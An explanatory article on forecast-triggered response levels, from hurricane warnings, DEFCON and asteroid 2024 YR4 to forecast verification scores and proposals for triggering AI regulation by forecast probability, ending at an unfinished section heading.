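# Response levels triggered by forecasts of catastrophic and AI-related risk

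## What response levels tied to forecasts are

A response level is a step on a scale of preparation for an emergency. Each level has a condition for entering it and a set of actions to take. Some emergency services move up a level on a forecast, which gives people time to act, while many others move up only after harm has begun. Governments and aid agencies run forecast-based systems for storms, floods and other hazards, and since 2023 researchers and companies have been adapting parts of the design to artificial intelligence (AI).

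US hurricane alerts tie two levels of household preparation to forecasts. The National Hurricane Center, the federal office that forecasts tropical storms, issues a hurricane watch for an area when hurricane conditions (sustained winds of at least 74 mph) are possible there, and a hurricane warning when it expects them. According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks*, the watch comes 48 hours before the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds (at least 39 mph), and the warning 36 hours before. The center times its alerts to these weaker winds because outdoor preparation may be unsafe once they arrive. According to the National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?*, households under a watch should prepare the home and review their evacuation plan, and those under a warning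 should finish preparing and leave if officials direct them to.

The forecast here is the center's estimate of where the storm will go, when it will get there and how strong it will be. The trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that moves the system to another level. Hurricane winds must be "possible" for a watch and "expected" for a warning. The watch or warning is the level, and boarding up windows or driving inland is the action. These parts can change separately. For example, the center updates its forecast at least every six hours, but a town may stay under the same watch through several updates. The public definitions don't attach a number to "possible" or "expected", so a forecaster has to judge when hurricane winds have gone from possible to expected.

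Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. The danger level is the severity at which an event starts to cause the harm that the system exists to prevent. The center can issue a hurricane watch for a disturbance that has not yet become a tropical cyclone if the forecast for land is bad enough.

### Likelihood, present conditions and readiness

Scales with numbered or coloured steps look much alike, but one may grade how likely a threat is, another what is happening now, and another how ready the responders are.

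Britain's terrorism threat levels measure how likely an attack is. *Terrorism threat levels*, by the domestic security service MI5, defines five: an attack is highly unlikely at "low", possible but not likely at "moderate", likely at "substantial", highly likely at "severe", and highly likely in the near future at "critical". The national level was severe in September 2026, according to the site banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). A change of level does not by itself require the public to do anything. ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism advice service, sets out a separate readiness scale for people who run buildings and crowded places, with three building response levels: normal, heightened and exceptional. Site managers consider both the national threat level and the weaknesses of their own site, so two buildings can be at different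 response levels on the same day. Having separate scales also lets the government publish the threat level while each site keeps its security measures private.

New Zealand's Volcanic Alert Level grades a volcano's current activity from 0 to 5, but people took it for a forecast after the deadly eruption on 9 December 2019 of Whakaari/White Island, a volcano popular with tour groups. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reported that the level before the eruption was 2, for moderate to heightened unrest, and that regular tours continued at that level. Scientists raised it only after the eruption. On 12 December, with no further eruption, they lowered it from 3 back to 2. Yet *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), a release from GNS Science, the institute that monitors the volcano, put the chance of another eruption in the next 24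 hours at 50–60%. A bulletin by the volcanologist Geoff Kilgour added that volcanic tremor had climbed to very high levels overnight. The Business Standard reported that the chance of an eruption had risen that day, whereas GNS Science called it unchanged. Under either account, visitors would have been wrong to conclude from the lower level that the island had become safer.

A scale of present activity also depends on instruments. During a later eruptive episode, 1XX's *Whakaari Keeps Rumbling as Two-Year Eruption Cycle Continues* reported that scientists were not setting the island's level below 2 because, without working equipment there, they could not tell level 1 from level 2.

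The World Health Organization (WHO) ran into a different confusion in 2009, between present conditions and readiness. Its influenza scale had six phases, and on 11 June it declared Phase 6 for the H1N1 virus because the virus was spreading in communities in several regions of the world. The phase measured only spread. A regional director explained in a statement from WHO (2009) that it was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous", and most cases were mild. But the declaration would also bring some vaccine makers' advance-purchase contracts into effect, so a description of the virus's spread also served as an order to prepare. Critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich the manufacturers. An outside committee, whose findings appear in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of this and concluded that WHO had held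 back until the spread was undeniable. The committee did fault the scale for having "more stages than differentiated responses", meaning that officials could move from one phase to the next without changing what anyone had to do.

Readiness is also easy to confuse with likelihood. The US military used to grade security at its bases by "terrorist threat conditions". *THREATCON System*, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, describes these conditions first as levels of threat and in the next sentence as recommended security measures. In 2001 the Department of Defense renamed them "force protection conditions" but kept the measures the same. Under the old name, people could easily take a stricter check at the gate to mean that an attack had become more likely.

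### DEFCON as a readiness scale

DEFCON, short for defense readiness condition, is the early model of a readiness scale. Until 1959 US commands each had their own readiness conditions. A historical summary by NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, records the concern that these differences could have caused "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, approved a common set of five conditions on 25 August 1959 and put it into force on 1 November. Their memo, quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), called "a uniform system of progressive readiness" essential to directing commands clearly. The five levels probably originated with the Joint Chiefs, although Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* credits them to a US–Canadian agreement that followed mix-ups in an air-defence exercise.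 The NORAD summary treats the two countries' agreement of autumn 1959 as a separate matter, about how their governments would consult before raising the readiness of NORAD's forces.

DEFCON levels run from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent, and commanders write plans for each level in advance. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, US forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3. Officers in underground missile capsules shut the blast doors, took their launch keys and authentication cards out of the safe and kept them on the console until the alert ended. On Guam, air crews prepared extra B-52 bombers for launch. Nobody had to work out a response that night, which is the main attraction of fixing levels beforehand.

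DEFCON has levels and actions, but the 1973 alert was not triggered by a forecast crossing a set threshold. A crisis group under Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, ordered the alert after intelligence reports that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Kissinger wanted a gesture dramatic enough to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East. Because the alert level was partly an attempt to change the odds of a wider war, it would have been a mistake to read it as an estimate of those odds. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes a long series of US alerts, from Berlin in 1948 to Korea in the 1970s, whose stated purpose was to deter adversaries or support diplomacy.

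Actions chosen in advance can also be badly suited to an emergency. On 11 September 2001 the authorities ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide because, according to the former missile officer Bruce Blair, it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. According to Smithsonian magazine, the military knew the level was a poor match for hijacked airliners. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, a preparation for nuclear war that the attack did not require.

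### Events, capabilities and probabilities as triggers

Triggers differ in what has to be true before the response level changes. Suppose a government fears that somebody will use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. It could respond to an observed event, raising its readiness after police uncover an attempt. It could use a capability trigger and act once tests show that a model can guide a novice through the work, or once the developer can no longer show that it can't. Or it could use a forecast trigger, which depends on the predicted probability of a future event, and act when forecasters put the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack within the next year above an agreed figure, say 2%.

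Observed events are the easiest triggers to verify, but they usually come latest. The volcanic alert level at Whakaari was raised after the eruption, and WHO declared Phase 6 when rapid containment of the virus had long been infeasible.

Capability triggers can take effect before any harm occurs. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describes commitments based on them as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. One argument for this form is that people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same commitment, since neither side has to accept the other's forecast. But dangerous capabilities are hard to test for. A model that fails a test might pass with different prompts or better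 tools, and a model that passes may have memorised similar tasks. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, with the protections due when tests suggest that the capability is close. This requires some prediction of what the model can do, but not of the chance that anyone will use it to cause harm.

A forecast trigger is based directly on the estimated probability of a harmful event. It can take into account everything relevant, including people's intentions and the state of defences, and can give the longest lead time, but it is only as good as the forecast. Most AI schemes in force are triggered by observed incidents or measured capabilities, and AI triggers based on forecast probabilities are mainly proposals.

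Storm warnings are the oldest of these systems. The British naval officer Robert FitzRoy began sending them to ports in 1861. The common military readiness scale followed in 1959. In the mid-2010s, humanitarian agencies began setting aside money to be released when a flood or drought was forecast, a practice now called anticipatory action. Work on if-then commitments for AI started in 2023. By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar ones.

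### Counting warnings against events

Whatever the hazard, a yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes, which Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* sets out for floods. An early set of tornado forecasts supplies real numbers. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur in a given district and period, with these results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
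|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning: hits ÷ (hits + misses). Finley's was 28 ÷ 51, or 55%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that had a warning: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives). Finley's was 72 ÷ 2,752, or 2.6%.
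- Precision is the share of warnings that an event followed: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). Finley's was 28 ÷ 100, or 28%.
- The base rate is how often the event happens whatever the forecast: (hits + misses) ÷ all cases. For these tornadoes it was 51 ÷ 2,803, or 1.8%.

The names of these measures also cause confusion. Newcastle University calls the hit rate the "probability of detection". The Japan Meteorological Agency uses a "false alarm ratio", which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings, or one minus precision. Writers abbreviate both this ratio and the false alarm rate to FAR, but the two can differ greatly. For Finley's forecasts, the ratio is 72% and the rate is 2.6%.

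For rare events, the overall share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of their usefulness. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a forecaster who never warned of a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time and been useless. A more helpful measure is how much more likely the event is after a warning. A tornado was about fifteen times as likely after one of Finley's warnings as it was in general (28% against 1.8%), even though most of the warnings were false.

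How many warnings turn out false depends heavily on the base rate. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley just as good at telling dangerous days from safe ones (the same *h* and *f*), his precision would have dropped from 28% to under 4%, or about 26 false alarms for every hit. Catastrophes are rarer than tornadoes, so warnings of them will tend to have low precision even when the forecasters are skilled.

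The designers can adjust this trade-off by changing the probability at which a warning goes out. Lowering it turns some misses into hits and some correct negatives into false alarms, which can be sensible. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting fog too often.

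## Stating what is forecast: hazard, place, severity and deadline

Each of Finley's tornado forecasts covered a particular district and period, so he could classify it as a hit or a false alarm by checking whether a tornado had occurred there during that time. A statement such as "the tornado risk in the Midwest is serious" could not be classified this way.

A forecast trigger needs the same precision. If two officials can look at the same events afterwards and disagree about whether the predicted event happened, nobody can count hits and misses or check whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Loose wording also causes trouble before the event. Forecasters who read a question differently are estimating different things, and their average may cross the trigger only because of how some of them read it.

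### A template for AI forecasts

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes regulating AI developers according to the forecast probability of disaster. Each forecast would need to be as exact as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, prediction markets where traders win or lose money depending on how a question is settled. It would have five parts, shown here with Abaluck's example of a biological incident involving GPT-7, a future OpenAI model:

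| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access (open to outside software developers) before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | By 1 June 2029 |
| Geographic scope | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for" cause (without it, the incident would not have happened) or a substantial contributing factor |

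The forecast is conditional on a decision that somebody can still change. Abaluck gives three examples of the missing safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk ones, and giving different users different levels of access. The forecast also requires GPT-7 to play a causal role, which excludes a natural pandemic or an attack by people who used GPT-7 only to book flights.

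Even this wording leaves room for dispute. OpenAI might adopt two of the three safeguards. An epidemic might begin in May 2029 and pass a million deaths in September. Investigators might never learn which software the attackers used, and the template doesn't specify who would decide. The time at risk also depends on the release date. A release in June 2027 would leave two years before the deadline, while a release in May 2028 would leave only one. Setting the deadline at twelve months after release would make the time at risk the same whatever the release date.

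A harder problem is that a response triggered by a forecast can prevent that forecast from being settled. If a high probability leads a regulator to block the release, nobody can check a forecast that was conditional on that release. Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether forecasters are accurate, so Abaluck applies the same template to more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents.

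### Choosing a danger level

The severity in a forecast should relate to the danger level, the point at which harm begins. This depends on what is exposed as well as on the physical event. A 40 mph wind does little damage to a brick house but can knock someone off a ladder.

A biological attack can do serious harm while killing far fewer than a million people. If an attack killed 50,000, the answer to Abaluck's example question would still be "no", as it would if nothing had happened. A high threshold keeps attention on the worst outcomes, and few people would dispute that an attack on that scale had occurred. But a health ministry would need to prepare for much smaller attacks. Forecasters could answer the same question for 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, and different agencies could tie their triggers to different answers.

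### Thresholds for asteroids

Asteroid specialists have had to settle how large an object must be, how likely to hit and how soon. Two international groups set up on the UN's recommendation share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observers and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that would plan a mission to study or deflect the object. Their thresholds appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

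| Action | Size | Chance of impact | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 10 m | Over 1% | No limit |
| Authorities begin planning on the ground | Over 20 m | Over 10% | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | Over 50 m | Over 1% | Within 50 years |

The two smaller sizes, 10 and 20 metres, are based on the danger to people on the ground. Most objects over 10 metres could produce a blast or fragments that reach the ground. The groups chose 20 metres for planning on the ground after an object of about 18 metres exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. SMPAG describes the 1% chance of impact used for warnings as a compromise between alarming people too readily and telling them too late.

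The two kinds of planning differ because they need different information. Mission planners can start before anyone knows where an asteroid would land, because a spacecraft that pushes it off course protects everyone. They also need the most time, ideally several decades. Emergency planners need to know the "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth's surface along which the object might fall. SMPAG reasons that the corridor becomes clear enough to use when the probability of impact reaches around 10%.

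### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the response from interviews and about 900 emails. The figures below come from that paper, the two groups' notices and a list of dates from BBC Sky at Night Magazine.

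| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Observers keep tracking it |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA staff prepare for a possible notification |
| 27–28 January | 1.2% | Three orbit centres agree that it has passed 1%; NASA alerts US agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sends its warning to the UN's space office, which informs member states the next day |
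| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides it is too early to act |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG again decides to wait |
| 7 February | 2.3% | No new threshold crossed |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The peak; no new threshold crossed |
| 19 February | 1.5% | |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The chance is back below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN closes the case |

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to meet IAWN's criteria, and the network sent out its first warning outside an exercise, as its 1% threshold required. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the date and probability of impact, the corridor at risk, the asteroid's size of 40–90 metres, and the distance at which the blast could do damage, up to 50 km. It also told governments that by April the chance of impact could climb to "a couple tens of percent", but would more likely fall below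 1%.

It was less clear whether 2024 YR4 met the threshold for mission planning. The impact probability was high enough, but the size estimates ranged from below the 50-metre minimum to above it. When astronomers have only an object's brightness, the criteria use an absolute magnitude cut-off of 26 instead, and 2024 YR4 easily met that at about 23.8 (lower numbers are brighter). In its statements, SMPAG treated the threshold as a reason to meet and discuss the asteroid, and put off decisions on missions until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. NASA reasoned that waiting would cause little delay and provide much better data. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope later put the size at about 60 metres, above the minimum, but by then the asteroid no longer posed a danger to Earth.

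Planning on the ground never began, because the chance of impact stayed well below 10%. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided to issue another formal notice only if the probability rose above 10% or dropped below 1%. The rise from 1.3% to 3.1% therefore made news around the world without changing the response level. The orbit centres also calculated different peaks, with NASA's at 3.1%, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) at 2.8% and an Italian centre's at 2.3%. A trigger set at 2.5% would therefore have needed a rule for which centre's estimate to use.

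The 1% threshold was reached too late for some useful observations. Radar can measure an asteroid's path very precisely, but only while it is close. The only suitable radar working at the time, at Goldstone in California, might have been able to detect 2024 YR4 until 29 December at the latest, a month before IAWN's warning. At that point NASA had not confirmed even a low level of concern about the object. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but Borzych reports that its astronomers had not yet heard of the object's status. NASA and its partners have since tested automatic alerts at a much lower level of concern, which suits a response that takes as little effort as pointing a telescope or a radar dish.

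#### The risk corridor

The corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. The Express Tribune (2025) counted more than 110 million people at risk and listed Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai among the cities on the path. Scientific American noted that much of the corridor was open sea.

A map like this is easy to misread because it shows where the asteroid could land if it hits, but leaves out the much larger region of space through which it could pass safely. Suppose the corridor was 20,000 km long, every point along it was equally likely to be hit, and the blast would do damage up to 50 km away. A city in the middle of the corridor would be damaged by an impact anywhere along roughly 100 km of it, or 0.5% of its length. When the probability of the asteroid hitting Earth peaked at 3.1%, the risk to that city would have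 been 3.1% × 0.5%, or about 1 in 6,500. A risk that low would not justify drawing up evacuation plans in Lagos, but the 3.1% risk to the planet as a whole was a good reason to keep tracking the asteroid with telescopes.

NASA decided not to publish detailed risk assessments for particular areas unless the probability rose further. An amateur scientist instead posted a fairly accurate risk corridor online. A newspaper redrew it across several countries that weren't on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

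#### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

The chance of impact depended on how much of the range of possible positions the Earth took up, and early observations left that range very wide. If the possible positions are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long, the Earth, about 12,756 km across, covers 1.3% of it. When better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. A few more observations shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to almost nothing.

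ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall in the estimated impact probability as the usual pattern. The asteroid's course never changed. The fall doesn't show that 3.1% was a bad estimate, because if such estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids at that level will miss. In mid-January, NASA's analysts had already forecast a 70% chance that the estimate would later pass 1%. An agency with such a forecast can prepare its notices and contact lists before the estimate reaches the trigger.

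#### The Moon

When the danger to Earth ended, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon at 1.7%. By June 2025 the estimate had risen to 4.3%, higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been. No warning followed, because the warning thresholds apply only to impacts on Earth, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office has instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

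A lunar impact could still have done damage near Earth. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, estimated an overall chance of about 1% that the asteroid would strike a part of the Moon from which more than a tenth of the escaping debris would reach Earth within days. Satellites could then have encountered as many small particles as they normally do in several years, perhaps a decade. The thresholds did not cover this damage because they defined the place as the Earth's surface.

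Ground-based telescopes could not have seen asteroid 2024 YR4 again until 2028, but the Webb telescope found it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used the new positions to cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's 2032 path by a factor of about 32. The asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) announced in March that a lunar impact was no longer possible.

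### Place and expected damage in weather warnings

Storm forecasters can be much more specific about place. A hurricane watch or warning and its countdown apply only to a named stretch of coast. One county may be evacuating while another farther along the coast, in the path of the same storm, is still checking its supplies.

The area also determines what counts as a correct warning. The National Ocean Service defines a hurricane warning as meaning that hurricane conditions are expected "somewhere within the specified area", so a warning can be correct even if a town inside the area gets only a breeze. Forecasters could make more of their warnings correct by drawing larger areas, but more people would then prepare for hurricane conditions that never reach them.

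Wind and water also need separate warnings. Since 2017 the National Hurricane Center has issued alerts for storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. The National Weather Service tells people under a surge warning to check for evacuation orders, but a household on higher ground may only need protection from the wind. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, two forecast offices had no suitable alert for the most violent hurricane winds, so they issued 11 tornado warnings for places where no tornado was coming. The Weather Service later created an extreme wind warning, which forecasters issue just before such winds arrive, for the smallest area possible and no more than two hours.

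Some weather services now base their warnings on expected damage. Britain's Met Office rates each event's likelihood and impact, both in four steps from very low to high, and plots them on a grid. The position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. Impact means effects such as flooded homes, blocked roads and power cuts, so it depends on where and when the weather arrives. Ten centimetres of snow may lead to a higher warning over a city at rush hour than over empty hills.

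A grid like this stops forecasters from ignoring an unlikely disaster, but it gives very different situations the same colour. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely, in which case a commuter might leave early, or that severe damage is possible but unlikely, in which case a hospital might check its generators. The Met Office publishes the grid position with the warning so that people can tell which they face. The problem would be greater for an AI warning scale, because a likely wave of AI-assisted fraud and an unlikely pandemic could share a colour but need different agencies to respond.

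### What place means for AI risk

A storm does its damage where it is. An AI model can run in a data centre in one country for a user in a second country who causes harm in a third. A forecast can therefore specify where the danger comes from, where the harm would fall, or both, and the choice decides who can act on it:

| Place in the forecast | Responses it allows |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | Inspect the developer, tighten its security, pause a training run |
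| Model | Test it again, add safeguards, delay or withdraw it |
| Deployment | Restrict certain users or uses and leave the rest open |
| Sector, such as banking or electricity | Warn the firms at risk, repair weak software, prepare to work by hand |
| Country | Prepare hospitals and emergency services, stock medicines |

The first three are places where the danger starts. Acting there, like deflecting an asteroid, protects people without anyone having to know where the harm would have fallen. It works only while somebody controls the source. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people have copies. Preparation in the sectors and countries at risk then matters more.

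Abaluck's biological example specifies the company, the model, the type of access and the missing safeguards, but the deaths may occur anywhere. OpenAI or its regulator could use it to decide whether to delay the release, but it would not help a health minister in Kenya or Canada work out how much medicine to buy.

Even when a forecast identifies the source of a risk, a regulator can't tell from a high probability alone what needs to be done. Comparing forecasts for a release with and without safeguards could mislead the regulator about whether the safeguards help. If OpenAI would add them only after alarming test results, the forecast with safeguards would describe a more dangerous model, so it could be the higher of the two even though the safeguards reduce the risk. Abaluck accepts that a forecast of each intervention's effect is more useful in principle, but warns that it would depend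 heavily on the details of the intervention.

Most of these options are unavailable when a forecast specifies neither the source of the risk nor the place where harm would occur. Suppose forecasters see a 2% chance that some AI model will help cause a biological disaster somewhere in the world within a year. That could justify measures that help everywhere, such as watching for new diseases, developing vaccines or negotiating between governments. But it gives no grounds for pausing one laboratory rather than another, and every developer can reply that the risk comes from its competitors. It is also hard to know when to end the response, because the 2% isn't tied to any particular model or safeguard.

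Dividing the forecast by place can hide a high total risk. If ten laboratories each have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, none comes near a trigger of 1%, although their combined risk is about 2%. Regulators would need a trigger for the total as well as one for each laboratory, and a rule agreed in advance for who must act when only the total is too high.

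## Measuring how reliable a forecast is

People can check a forecast against what happened if it specifies exactly what it predicts, but a single check shows very little about how reliable the forecast was, as with the 3.1% estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasts of heavy rain, notes that no probability between 0% and 100% is strictly right or wrong on one occasion. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts and their outcomes.

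### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events given a 40% chance about 40% of the time, and so on. A forecaster discriminates well if the probabilities are higher before events than before non-events. It is possible to do either without the other. Suppose a river floods in 10 weeks out of 100, and three people forecast it every week:

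- Ana says 10% every week.
- Boris says 60% before each of the 10 floods and 40% before each of the other 90 weeks.
- Clara says 40% in 20 of the weeks, 8 of which bring a flood, and 2.5% in the remaining 80, 2 of which do.

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to move the sandbags. Boris's probabilities are badly wrong, but he discriminates perfectly, since the river always floods when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. Clara is calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

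The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, so lower is better:

- Ana: (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) ÷ 100 = 0.09
- Boris: (10 × 0.4² + 90 × 0.4²) ÷ 100 = 0.16
- Clara: (8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025²) ÷ 100 = 0.0675

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, gives a formula that splits the score into three parts:

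Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Forecasts are first grouped by stated probability. The calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and how often the event happened in the group, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

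| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Boris | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −78% |
| Clara | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 | 25% |

The last column shows forecast skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast. The reference forecast here gives the base rate every time, as Ana does, so Clara's skill is 1 − 0.0675 ÷ 0.09, or 25%.

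Boris has the worst score, yet his forecasts would make the best trigger for anyone who had studied his record and learned to act at 60%. Someone who took his numbers literally and acted at 20% would act every week. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) likewise write in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* that users can take a probability at face value only if it is calibrated, and otherwise need past data to adjust the point at which they act. Adjusting that point would not help with Ana's forecasts, because they are the same before a flood as before a dry week.

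The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, but a worse 0.10 by saying either 0% or 20%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The property is useful when forecasters know that their forecasts may be used to decide whether to release money or stop a project.

### What was wrong with Finley's 96.6%

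Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were yes-or-no statements, so they need different measures. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert objected that never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) follows the debate over the next decade. That debate produced most of the measures below, though some now have different names.

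| Measure | Calculation for Finley | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Threat score | 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert score | (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) | 0.216 | 0 |
| Heidke score | (2,708 − 2,656) ÷ (2,803 − 2,656) | 0.355 | 0 |
| Peirce score | 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.523 | 0 |

The threat score leaves out the correct negatives, which dominate the accuracy figure. The Gilbert score also subtracts the hits Finley could expect by chance. Issuing 100 warnings at random would have produced about 1.8 hits. The Heidke score removes chance successes from the accuracy figure, and the Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on all four.

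Meteorologists still disagree about which score to use. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) argues that only the Peirce score is adequate for rare, severe events. One advantage is that it doesn't depend on the base rate. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley just as good at recognising dangerous days, his Peirce score would have stayed at 0.523, while his threat score would have fallen below 0.04. Many common measures shrink like this as events become rarer, and *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007) warns that this gives a misleading picture of the forecasts.

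But JWGFVR cautions that for rare events the Peirce score nearly equals the hit rate. Doubling Finley's false alarms to 144 would lower the score only from 0.523 to 0.497, but it would cut precision from 28% to 16%. An agency that pays for each false alarm therefore needs to see precision as well.

All these figures also depend on knowing when a tornado occurred. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations and still considered them too few for the area, so some of his false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

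### How skill changes with lead time

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, check the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts at lead times from 12 hours to five days. They measure skill against simple statistical models that use the habits of past storms and the recent behaviour of the current one, but no other information about the atmosphere. These are the averages for 2020–2024, converted to miles:

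| Lead time | Error in Atlantic storm position | Skill | Error in eastern Pacific wind speed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 26 miles | 49% | 7 mph | 23% |
| 24 hours | 39 miles | 64% | 10 mph | 28% |
| 36 hours | 53 miles | 70% | 12 mph | 33% |
| 48 hours | 68 miles | 71% | 15 mph | 33% |
| 72 hours | 103 miles | 70% | 18 mph | 27% |
| 96 hours | 148 miles | 65% | 20 mph | 21% |
| 120 hours | 213 miles | 57% | 21 mph | 14% |

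Forecast errors grow with lead time, but skill rises before it falls. Over 12 hours a storm has little time to change course, so a simple model is hard to beat. Forecasters improve on it most at around two days. After that their advantage shrinks, and at five days they miss the wind speed by 21 mph on average, compared with 25 mph for the model. In 2025 the centre's five-day skill for wind speed in the eastern Pacific was much higher, at 38%, but that figure comes from only 67 forecasts.

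For some hazards, forecasts lose all skill before the end of the period they cover. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which heat stress forecasts beat the historical average for up to 10 days. In the paper's own tests at European weather stations, statistical correction significantly improved the forecasts only up to day 6.

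Calibration can change with lead time too. The hurricane centre also publishes the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. From 2023 to 2025 its two-day probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but its seven-day probabilities were mostly too low. If an agency used the same 40% trigger for both, the real risk when it acted on the seven-day forecast would be higher than it intended.

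### When the event is too rare to check

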